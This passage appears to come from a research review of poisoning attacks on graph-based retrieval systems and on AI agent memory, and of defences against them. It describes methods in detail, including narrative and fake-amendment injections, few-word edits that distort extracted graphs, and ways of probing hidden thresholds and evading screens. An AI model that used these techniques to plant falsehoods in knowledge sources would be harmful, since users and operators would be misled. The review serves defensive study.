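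Chen and colleagues explain the advantage with conditional perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text Y after reading a text X:

C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|)

Here |Y| is the length of Y in tokens, the word fragments a model reads. Let f be the true fact, f* the false one and L the story that leads from one to the other, with L and f* both n tokens long. If the story makes the ending almost certain, then

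```
lie on its own:        C-PPL = p(f* | f)^(−1/n)
story, then the lie:   C-PPL ≈ p(L | f)^(−1/2n)
```

They assume that the story is also more probable than the bare lie, but the argument works almost as well without this assumption. If both are equally surprising and the lie alone has a perplexity of 100, the story and the lie together have a perplexity of 10, because the same amount of surprise is spread over twice as many tokens. The argument's weakness is its assumption that the ending is nearly certain, since most stories could end in several ways. The experiments measured the attack's success but not its perplexity, so the derivation is better read as a motive for the design than as an explanation of the results.

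An ablation on the story questions gives firmer evidence. The table shows success rates against LightRAG, in per cent.

| Version of the attack | Local search | Global search |
|---|---|---|
| Full KEPo | 63.3 | 50.7 |
| Without the path to the true fact | 45.4 | 38.7 |
| Without the path to the false fact | 46.5 | 33.2 |
| Without either path | 36.6 | 29.3 |
| PoisonedRAG | 36.8 | 28.8 |

Without its paths, KEPo performs almost the same as PoisonedRAG. Its advantage on these questions therefore came from fitting the falsehood to the graph, as the template view predicts.

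Adapting the attack to graphs didn't make it less effective on plain retrieval, where KEPo matched PoisonedRAG at 79.8%. KEPo recovered about four fifths of the drop in PoisonedRAG's success between plain retrieval and GraphRAG's local search, but only about three tenths of the drop under global search. On MuSiQue with global search, KEPo succeeded 10.3% of the time, slightly less often than CorruptRAG. An attacker who knows how communities form can write text that joins the right one, but that text still has to outweigh everything else in the community.

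Chen and colleagues also tried linking the poisoned texts for several questions to build a larger false community. This raised average success by one to two points on every graph system. Linking a false statement to true facts seems to help far more than linking it to other false statements. Linking too many texts slightly reduced success, because the later ones were less and less related to one another.

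The attack often succeeded even when no poisoned text ranked first in the search results. On the medical questions with LightRAG's local search, a poisoned text ranked first 4.9% of the time and in the top ten 69.1% of the time, and the attack succeeded on 57.4% of questions. The model also received the genuine material, but it often answered from the poisoned update.

Three defences made almost no difference against KEPo. Rewording the user's question, instructing the model to ignore commands in retrieved text, and filtering passages that look like commands each left at least 98.6% of the poisoned text in place, and none lowered the attack's success rate against GraphRAG's global search by more than 0.6 points. This is a weak test, because KEPo's text contains no commands and doesn't depend on the wording of the question. Nobody tried a check on dates or sources. A check on dates alone might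 even help the attacker, because a system that prefers the newer of two conflicting statements would choose the false one.

An AI agent's memory has to accept updates all the time, and ShadowMerge, an attack published in May 2026, poisons memories of that kind.

### Editing text that is already there

These attacks all add text, whereas *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* examined what an attacker could do by changing a few words in a source the operator already trusts, such as a Wikipedia article.

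An edit combines a deletion with an addition. If the attacker changes Porto to Lyon in the sentence from which the program extracted Ana's birthplace, and no other document mentions Porto, the rebuilt graph contains only Lyon. Checking that she has only one birthplace then doesn't reveal the false statement.

The targeted version of the attack first decides where to edit. For each community that contains the entity in question, it computes

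V = (1 + D)(1 + C) / log(1 + length of the summary)

where D is the entity's number of links in that community and C is its betweenness, a measure of how often it lies on the shortest path between others. A high score means that the entity dominates a community with a short summary, so a small change will show. The attacker then takes the chunks of text connected with the entity and its immediate neighbours and ranks them by a weighted sum of their importance in the graph, their similarity to the question, and their emotional tone. A language model rewrites the top few.

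In the paper, this attacker has no access to the operator's graph but needs a graph to compute the score. Presumably the attacker builds a surrogate from the same public text, which is feasible for a Wikipedia article but much less so for a private collection. Chen and colleagues left the attack out of their comparison for this reason.

On *The Little Prince* and two Wikipedia articles about financial crises, the attack succeeded 91.3% of the time on average, compared with 70.4% for PoisonedRAG and 16.1% for crudely inserting emotional words. The success rate was 55.8% with one edited chunk, 81.3% with two and 91.2% with three, and further edits added little. Choosing chunks by graph position alone succeeded only 65.3% of the time.

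The paper's headline figure of 48 changed words in a text of 94,496 is the smallest edit for that book. The average edits were also small, at 155 words for the book and about 330 words, or 0.8% of the text, for the two articles.

The universal version attacks how a program merges mentions of the same entity, rather than implanting a chosen falsehood. A program that reads "Ben moved to Porto" and later "he was born there" has to work out that "he" is Ben and "there" is Porto. If the attacker changes "he" to "the man", the program may create a new entity and attach the birthplace to it instead of to Ben. Every resulting triple can be type-correct and even true in a sense, but Ben's record is missing his birthplace.

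For each chunk, a language model proposes small rewrites of this kind, and the attacker keeps the one with the highest value of

I = α · (change in entities) + β · (change in relations) + γ · (1 − similarity to the original)

The stated aim is to change the extracted graph while keeping the meaning, but the last term rewards a rewrite for being less similar to the original. The separate limit on the length of the edits is probably what kept them hard to notice.

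Changing 60 words in an article of 134,072 lowered accuracy from 95% to 50% on GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% on LightRAG. Swapping words for synonyms without regard to references lowered it only to 85% on both. The paper also reports that only 27.7% of the relations in the GraphRAG graph survived the attack. That figure is harder to believe as a measure of damage, because it would mean that 60 changed words destroyed about 274 of the graph's 379 relations. A language model seldom extracts exactly the same relations twice, and the paper doesn't report how many survive when the program rebuilds the graph from unchanged text.

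Two detectors that examined the text caught few of the poisoned chunks. One flagged chunks to which a language model assigned low probability, and the other prompted a language model with examples to pick out poisoned chunks. Against the targeted attack, the better detector caught 12% of the poisoned chunks, and 14% of the chunks it flagged were poisoned. Both detectors examined each chunk separately, and within a single chunk the edited sentence reads as naturally as the original.

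LogicPoison, presented at the ACL conference in 2026, swaps entities in the text for others of the same type. Exchanging Porto and Lyon, for example, would leave every sentence grammatical and every extracted triple type-correct, because both are cities. A type check could detect the swap only if it broke a narrower constraint, such as a link to a fact in a document that the attacker hadn't changed.

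### Passages against relations on one system

These studies use different collections, models and definitions of success, so comparing their results can't show whether an attack designed for the graph works better than one designed for text. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) compares the two on a single system. LightRAG built a graph of 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations from British building guidance, in which a question usually has a definite answer, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. The study's 150 questions were written for it, and the hypotheses were registered before any attack was run.

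The passage injection attack followed PoisonedRAG and the graph attack followed GRAGPoison, each with five passages per question. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's value and omitted the correct one. He predicted that the graph attack would do better, but it succeeded on 22 of the 150 questions and passage injection on 33. After He's correction for testing several hypotheses, the difference isn't large enough to show that the graph attack is worse, but it doesn't support the prediction.

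This only partly undercuts the template view, because LightRAG filtered out little in this set-up. It gives the answering model passages of the original text along with entities and relations from the graph, so a PoisonedRAG passage could bypass graph construction and reach the model unchanged. Passage injection still worked when He removed the graph from the search. Even with only one poisoned passage per question, the system cited that passage in every answer, yet the attack succeeded only 16.0% of the time on one half of the questions and 10.7% on the other. The model's choice among the evidence limited the attack, and GRAGPoison's shared relations do not address that choice.

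He had also removed the part of GRAGPoison that does address it. To keep the comparison clean, the narrative claimed that a rule didn't apply in certain cases, rather than that a newer rule had replaced it. The test of competing relations therefore left out recency, the most influential element of the original narrative.

In a small side experiment, he invented notices of a 2026 amendment for three provisions, one of which changed a stair's width from 800 mm to 900 mm. All 18 answers repeated the invented value and said that the amendment had replaced the original. The attack never succeeded by the strict definition, because the answers also mentioned the original value. The scoring marked many of them correct, although a reader who followed the stair answers would have built the stair to the wrong width. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they agree with Chen and colleagues'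 results and suggest that a measure that counts a success only when the true answer is missing will overlook this type of attack.

### What a combined defence caught

He then added three checks to the system. The first lowered the rank of any passage whose document wasn't on a list of official files. The second compared relations in the graph with a fixed table of 145 official values and removed those that conflicted. The third checked each sentence of an answer against the evidence it cited, and withheld the answer if the evidence didn't clearly support it. Layered defences for plain document retrieval work similarly. The table shows results for the 72 questions under the graph attack, in per cent, with a refusal counted as a wrong answer.

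| Checks in use | Attack success | Refused | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 0 | 42.1 |
| Source list | 2.3 | 0 | 85.7 |
| Table of values | 16.7 | 0 | 44.9 |
| Citation check | 4.6 | 72.2 | 4.6 |
| All three | 0 | 79.6 | 16.7 |

The full defence stopped every attack but was nearly useless because it refused four in five questions. An operator who compared defences only by how many attacks they stopped would therefore choose the wrong one. The citation check alone also lowered accuracy on unpoisoned questions from 89.7% to 15.4%.

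The table of values is the closest of the three to a validator for triples. It compared the graph with trusted outside figures, which are better reference data than most validators have, but it had no measurable effect. The false statement was that a provision didn't apply, and it contained no number to check against the table. Even when the check removed a relation, the poisoned passage could still reach the model as text.

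He also tried an attacker who knew about the table and moved the false value to a nearby quantity that the table didn't cover. No such quantity existed for 40 of the 72 questions. On the other 32, the attack succeeded in one of 96 answers even with every defence switched off, although the ordinary attack had done only slightly better on the same questions. Another version, designed to satisfy the citation check, was also no improvement. He couldn't properly test the full defence against either attack, because the source list had already removed all their passages.

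Most of the effect came from the source list, which does not depend on what a document says. To test whether the list also made the system reject legitimate new documents, He added a genuine 2026 amendment, left it off the list, and asked 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 17 correctly, compared with 16 when the amendment was on the list and 3 when it was not added at all.

LightRAG writes a description of each entity and relation when it builds the graph, and those descriptions don't record which document their wording came from. The filter kept the amendment's passages out, but their content still came in through the descriptions in 14 of the 16 cases that He could trace. Poisoned content got in the same way. None of the attacks that succeeded despite the source list had a poisoned passage among the citations, and in two that He examined closely, the false claim was in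 the descriptions. Once merging has blended a false sentence into the description of a real entity, filtering documents is too late to keep it out, and checking the form of triples won't catch it.

The results reported by He come from one system, one answering model and one set of regulations, and a graph with sources attached to its descriptions might behave differently. Attaching sources still wouldn't protect against every attack, since one from October 2026 alters the retrieval index itself, which checks on triples don't examine.

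## Which checks can an attacker not satisfy by form alone?

An attacker can't satisfy a check by form alone if it depends on something the attacker doesn't control, such as who asserted the triple, whether independent sources agree, or whether an outside record confirms it. Type checks, plausibility scores and mined rules use only the triple and the graph around it, so an attacker with a copy of the graph can run them in private and keep changing the triple until it passes. *TRIAGE* (2026), a paper on judging triples extracted from text, makes a similar distinction between whether the source text supports a triple and whether the triple fits the schema or contradicts other triples.

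In the notation used earlier for the attacker's search, G is the graph, P is the set of added triples and t is one of them:

```
form check:      v(t, G ∪ P)      = accept
outside check:   v(t, G ∪ P, S)   = accept
```

An attacker cannot satisfy a check by form alone if it compares the false triple with information stored outside the graph. A form check depends only on the graph and on what the attacker chooses, which is the false triple and the triples added to support it. If a birth register records that Ben was born in Porto, (Ben, bornIn, Lyon) will fail a check against the register no matter which supporting triples the attacker adds.

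| Check | What the attacker must do to pass it |
|---|---|
| Type, plausibility or rule | Choose another triple, or add supporting ones |
| Trusted source | Forge or steal the source's identity, or get it to publish the falsehood |
| Several independent sources | Do the same for as many sources as the check requires |
| Outside record | Alter the record, or pick a fact it doesn't cover |

An attacker can search for a false triple that passes schema and plausibility checks using only computing time, and nobody sees the failed attempts. Altering an outside record, such as a birth register, is a different kind of task because the attacker has to get into someone else's system, which has its own access controls and logs. But not every outside check is hard to beat, since an attacker who controls one trusted source can send any number of false triples through it.

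### Who asserted the triple

*Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes provenance as annotations on a statement's origin, including who asserted it, from which source, and when. RDF has several ways to attach these annotations, including nanopublications, which keep a claim, its provenance and its publication details in separate graphs.

These annotations are also data, so an attacker may be able to write them. A SHACL shape can require every citizenship statement to cite a source, but it can't verify that the citation is genuine. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested something similar when they attacked a graph of software code. When they pasted the false entries into the prompt, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro never accepted entries that only had the right names and mentioned a security standard, but both models accepted them in all 20 trials when the entries also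 cited invented code reviews and security audits.

A useful provenance check needs labels that the submitter can't write. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, a cryptographic signature that ties each entry to the event that created it. An edit made outside the normal process would have no valid signature.

The most developed test concerns the stored memories of AI agents, not triples. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) labels each memory by the authenticated channel it arrived through, regardless of its content. Anything derived from an untrusted memory stays untrusted. An untrusted memory can trigger a payment or a similar action only if two independent trusted parties confirm the relevant detail, or the user approves that exact action.

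The rule about derived memories is meant to stop laundering, where an agent might read a malicious web page and summarise it in its own words, so that the note looks like the agent's own work. An attacker can also get a trusted tool to repeat a falsehood, or plant several copies that seem to confirm one another. The table shows how often attacks succeeded across eight language models.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
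|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging the content | 0% | 68% |
| Following recorded links to the source | 0% | 47% |
| Labels fixed by origin | 0% | 0% |

Stricter judging of the content didn't solve the problem. In a separate test, the only setting that stopped every laundered attack also blocked every legitimate action. The strictest setting that allowed all the legitimate actions let through 25.9% of the attacks.

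Recorded links can fail when their weight drops too low. *MemLineage* (2026), which uses such links, includes a scripted test in which the link to an outside source starts with a weight of 0.9 and loses 30% of it with each further summary. By the fifth summary, the weight is 0.22, below the cutoff of 0.3, so the default policy treats the note as trusted.

Louck also checked the origin-based design exhaustively in a small formal model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. In that model, an attacker could succeed only by forging an origin label, compromising two independent trusted parties, or taking over the channel through which the user gives approval. The result assumes that the labels are correct to begin with. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) separates the question of how much protection a correct label gives from the question of whether a system can ensure that its labels are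 correct.

A knowledge graph could apply the same rule to derived facts. If the birthplace rule used an untrusted triple about Lyon to conclude that Ben was French, that conclusion would be untrusted too. LightRAG loses this trust information when it merges descriptions, which is how poisoned text got past the source list in the building-regulations study. He mentions a related gap in agents' graph memories, where a defence that checks only where retrieved records came from can miss an untrusted change to the graph that affects which records the system retrieves.

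Louck's guarantee covers actions but not answers, and biased answers remained common under every defence, including the origin-based one. That defence would therefore do little to protect a question-answering system whose only output is the statement that Ben is French.

### Whether an outside record confirms it

Few studies seem to have tested provenance or outside records on a knowledge graph under attack. One is the building-regulations study, which used a table of official values. In another small test, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues gave agents both the poisoned graph and a tool that searched the real source code. The search showed that the invented cleaning function didn't exist.

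With the graph alone, all three models trusted the false entry every time. With both tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never simply trusted it in ten trials each, and GPT-5-mini did so in two of eight valid trials. The models usually pointed out the contradiction and recommended further investigation. Telling them to verify what their tools returned had no measurable effect without a second source to consult.

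An adaptive attacker could plant a matching function in the source code. That would require permission to change the code, and such changes normally have to pass human review and automated tests, whereas the original attack needed only write access to the graph. The experiment used one unambiguous contradiction, so it doesn't show how agents would respond to a vaguer one.

It also matters whether the record is complete. In the trial described earlier, missing work records didn't make the agent doubt the function, because such records don't cover every change. But a function that isn't in the source code doesn't exist. Similarly, a complete register of births in Porto could contradict Ben's false birthplace by not listing him, which a newspaper archive couldn't do.

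An older copy of the graph can also serve as an outside record. When agents could see that an entry was missing from an earlier copy, they flagged it as suspicious. But when the attacker changed the properties of an existing function, models that saw both versions still trusted the new one in 96.6% to 100% of trials. Code changes often, so the false version looked like an ordinary update.

### Whether independent sources agree

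Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising any one source. If a check requires two sources and their security is independent, the chance of compromising both is 1%. If both sources copy birthplaces from the same database, the attacker needs to compromise only that database, and the chance is 10% again. Agreement between triples from the same submitter adds no protection. Ben's false birthplace and citizenship, for example, agree because the attacker wrote both.

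The main tests of agreement use retrieved documents. TriShieldRAG, the layered defence by Mohanty and colleagues, has three stages. It first screens each document for signs of poisoning, such as an exact copy of the user's question. It then gives each remaining document a trust score:

trust = 0.45 · provenance + 0.35 · agreement + 0.20 · relevance

Agreement is the share of a document's words that also appear in the other retrieved documents. The system drops documents that score below 0.35 and gives the rest to three language models from different companies. If at least two agree, it accepts their answer. Otherwise it removes the least trusted third of the documents and asks again.

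Against the original PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions, a standard question set, this defence cut the success rate from 79% to 1%. Nearly all of the improvement came from detecting the question copied into the poisoned documents. The adaptive attacker left the question out and gave each document an ordinary title. All 500 poisoned documents then passed the first stage, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% for the same documents without the defence. On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded 85% of the time with the defence and 86% without it. Mohanty and colleagues call this a negative result.

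The screen did make the attack less successful, though. Without a defence, an attacker would keep the copied question and succeed 79% of the time on Natural Questions. Evading the screen meant leaving the question out, which lowered the success rate to 62%. On HotpotQA, the rate fell only from 89% to 85%.

The later stages assume that poisoned documents are a minority of those retrieved. Mohanty and colleagues first put the limit at half, then measured the share at which poisoned documents start to score higher on agreement than genuine ones. That share was 0.214 on Natural Questions, 0.251 on HotpotQA and 0.558 on MS MARCO. Poisoned documents can score higher on agreement even when outnumbered, because documents written to support the same claim can share more words than genuine ones do.

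| Poisoned documents out of five | Attack success | Agreement among the three models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models agreed most when they were almost always wrong. They came from different companies but read the same documents, so their agreement did not show that independent sources agreed. Even with no poison present, the second vote led the system to discard a genuine document in 11 of 100 questions, because the models sometimes phrased the same fact differently.

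The experiment labelled the injected documents as poisoned, which gave them 0.1 for the provenance part of the score, while documents from unknown sources got 0.5. Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since a defender with such labels would already have found the poison. Even with this advantage, the defence failed against the adaptive attacker. An attacker who steals a trusted source's identity can also get past this stage, because a document from a trusted source gets 0.45 from provenance alone, which is enough that the system can never drop it here.

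*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee. It uses a separate encoder, a model that turns text into vectors, to measure how each document shifts the representation of the question. It then removes the part of the shift that all the documents share and finds the geometric median of the rest, the point with the smallest total distance to all the documents. The system is likely to drop documents that are far from the median or from their nearest neighbours.

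The theorem states that the final selection contains no poison and consists of half the retrieved documents, rounded up. It depends on three assumptions:

- Fewer than half of the retrieved documents are poisoned.
- The genuine documents point in similar directions, and their average isn't too close to zero.
- Every poisoned document differs from every genuine one by at least a minimum angle.

The gap between the two groups must also be large enough for the filter's cutoff to fall inside it. For k documents, of which k′ are poisoned, the poison can drag the median away from the genuine average by at most

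η = k / (k − 2k′) · Δ

where Δ is the largest distance between two genuine documents. With ten documents, the limit is 1.25Δ for one poisoned document and 5Δ for four, so the theorem's conditions become much harder to meet.

In the experiments, PoisonedRAG's average success rate was 6% with one poisoned document in ten, 12% with two, 22% with three and 36% with four. Poisoned documents were a minority in every case, so a majority of genuine documents isn't enough by itself. Much depends on the third assumption, and Quan and colleagues say that not every false document will satisfy it.

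A conforming false triple is designed to violate that assumption by resembling true ones. There may also be no majority of true values to compare it with. For example, the graph has no birthplace for Ben, so a false one would be the only one recorded.

### Secret and changing checks

An operator can also hide the details of a check, but an attacker may be able to infer them from accept-or-reject decisions. Suppose the attacker knows that a plausibility validator accepts France at a score of −0.1 and rejects Lyon at −2.24. If the attacker can find triples with suitable scores in between, each submission halves the range in which the cutoff could lie, and ten submissions narrow it to about 0.002.

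The operator could draw a new cutoff for each submission, say between −0.7 and −0.3. A triple that scores −0.6 then passes a quarter of the time, but an attacker who submits it five times has a 76% chance of getting it through at least once. Limits on resubmission would lower that chance, but they wouldn't stop the triple about France, which scores above every possible cutoff.

Quan and colleagues tested the RAGSentinel filter against three adaptive attackers who knew everything about the method except which encoder the defender used. Each attacker chose, from 50 candidate documents, the one most likely to evade a particular part of the filter. They succeeded 3% to 11% of the time, compared with 31% to 53% without a defence. The attackers practised on BGE-M3, which is also the paper's default encoder, so they had probably guessed the defender's encoder correctly. If so, keeping the encoder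 secret did little to lower the success rates. But the attackers couldn't submit documents and learn from the filter's decisions, and Quan and colleagues leave open what would happen if attackers could query the encoder.

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) also uses a second model to judge documents. One layer uses that model to group the documents and keeps the largest group. Another looks for wording copied from the question, and an optional third compares each document with what a language model learned in training. The threat described in the paper covers both structured and unstructured sources, but the tests used only text passages.

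The first two layers cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 67% to 3%. Paraphrasing the copied question raised it back to 32%, and almost all the poisoned documents still reached the top 50 search results. Adding the third layer lowered the rate to 15%. That layer uses the model's own knowledge, which the attacker can't edit, but it can't help where the model has none. It abstained on all ten questions about events after the model's training.

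Bin Munir and colleagues define four levels of attacker knowledge and test two: attackers who don't know about the defence, and attackers who know its general design. To counter better-informed attackers, they suggest rotating the judging models and randomising thresholds, but they haven't tested either. When they replaced the second model with the one the retriever already used, the attack's success rate didn't change significantly, which suggests that hiding the models may not help much.

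Probing a source check is less useful. It may reveal which sources the operator trusts, but the attacker still has to compromise one.

### What strict sourcing costs

Open graphs contain many facts with a weak source or none. Rejecting all of them would exclude some false triples but also many true ones. *MemLineage* faces a similar problem with agents' memories. Its default policy treats a memory with no recorded origin as trusted, so an attacker can evade the check by omitting the origin. A stricter policy prevents this but also blocks a legitimate task whose memories have no recorded origin.

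Requiring several sources would exclude even more true facts. If five independent sources each contain 30% of the true facts, about 83% of those facts appear in at least one source, but only 47% appear in two or more. Real sources overlap most on famous people and places, so the excluded facts would mainly be about lesser-known people like Ben. Missing facts also make such people easier targets, as the rare drugs were for Scorpius.

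A triple can cite a source that doesn't support it, so a citation alone isn't proof. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* argues that large graphs need automated checks of whether sources support the triples that cite them, since people can't check every source by hand.

*Utility Under Attack* points out that attack success rates don't show how much a defense interferes with ordinary tasks. For example, when Louck removed the rule that lets two trusted parties confirm outside information, attack success stayed at zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%.

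Operators can keep an unsourced triple but label it and limit how programs use it. For example, a website could show Ben's French citizenship as unconfirmed, while a program that checks whether he needs a visa ignores it until the French authorities confirm it.
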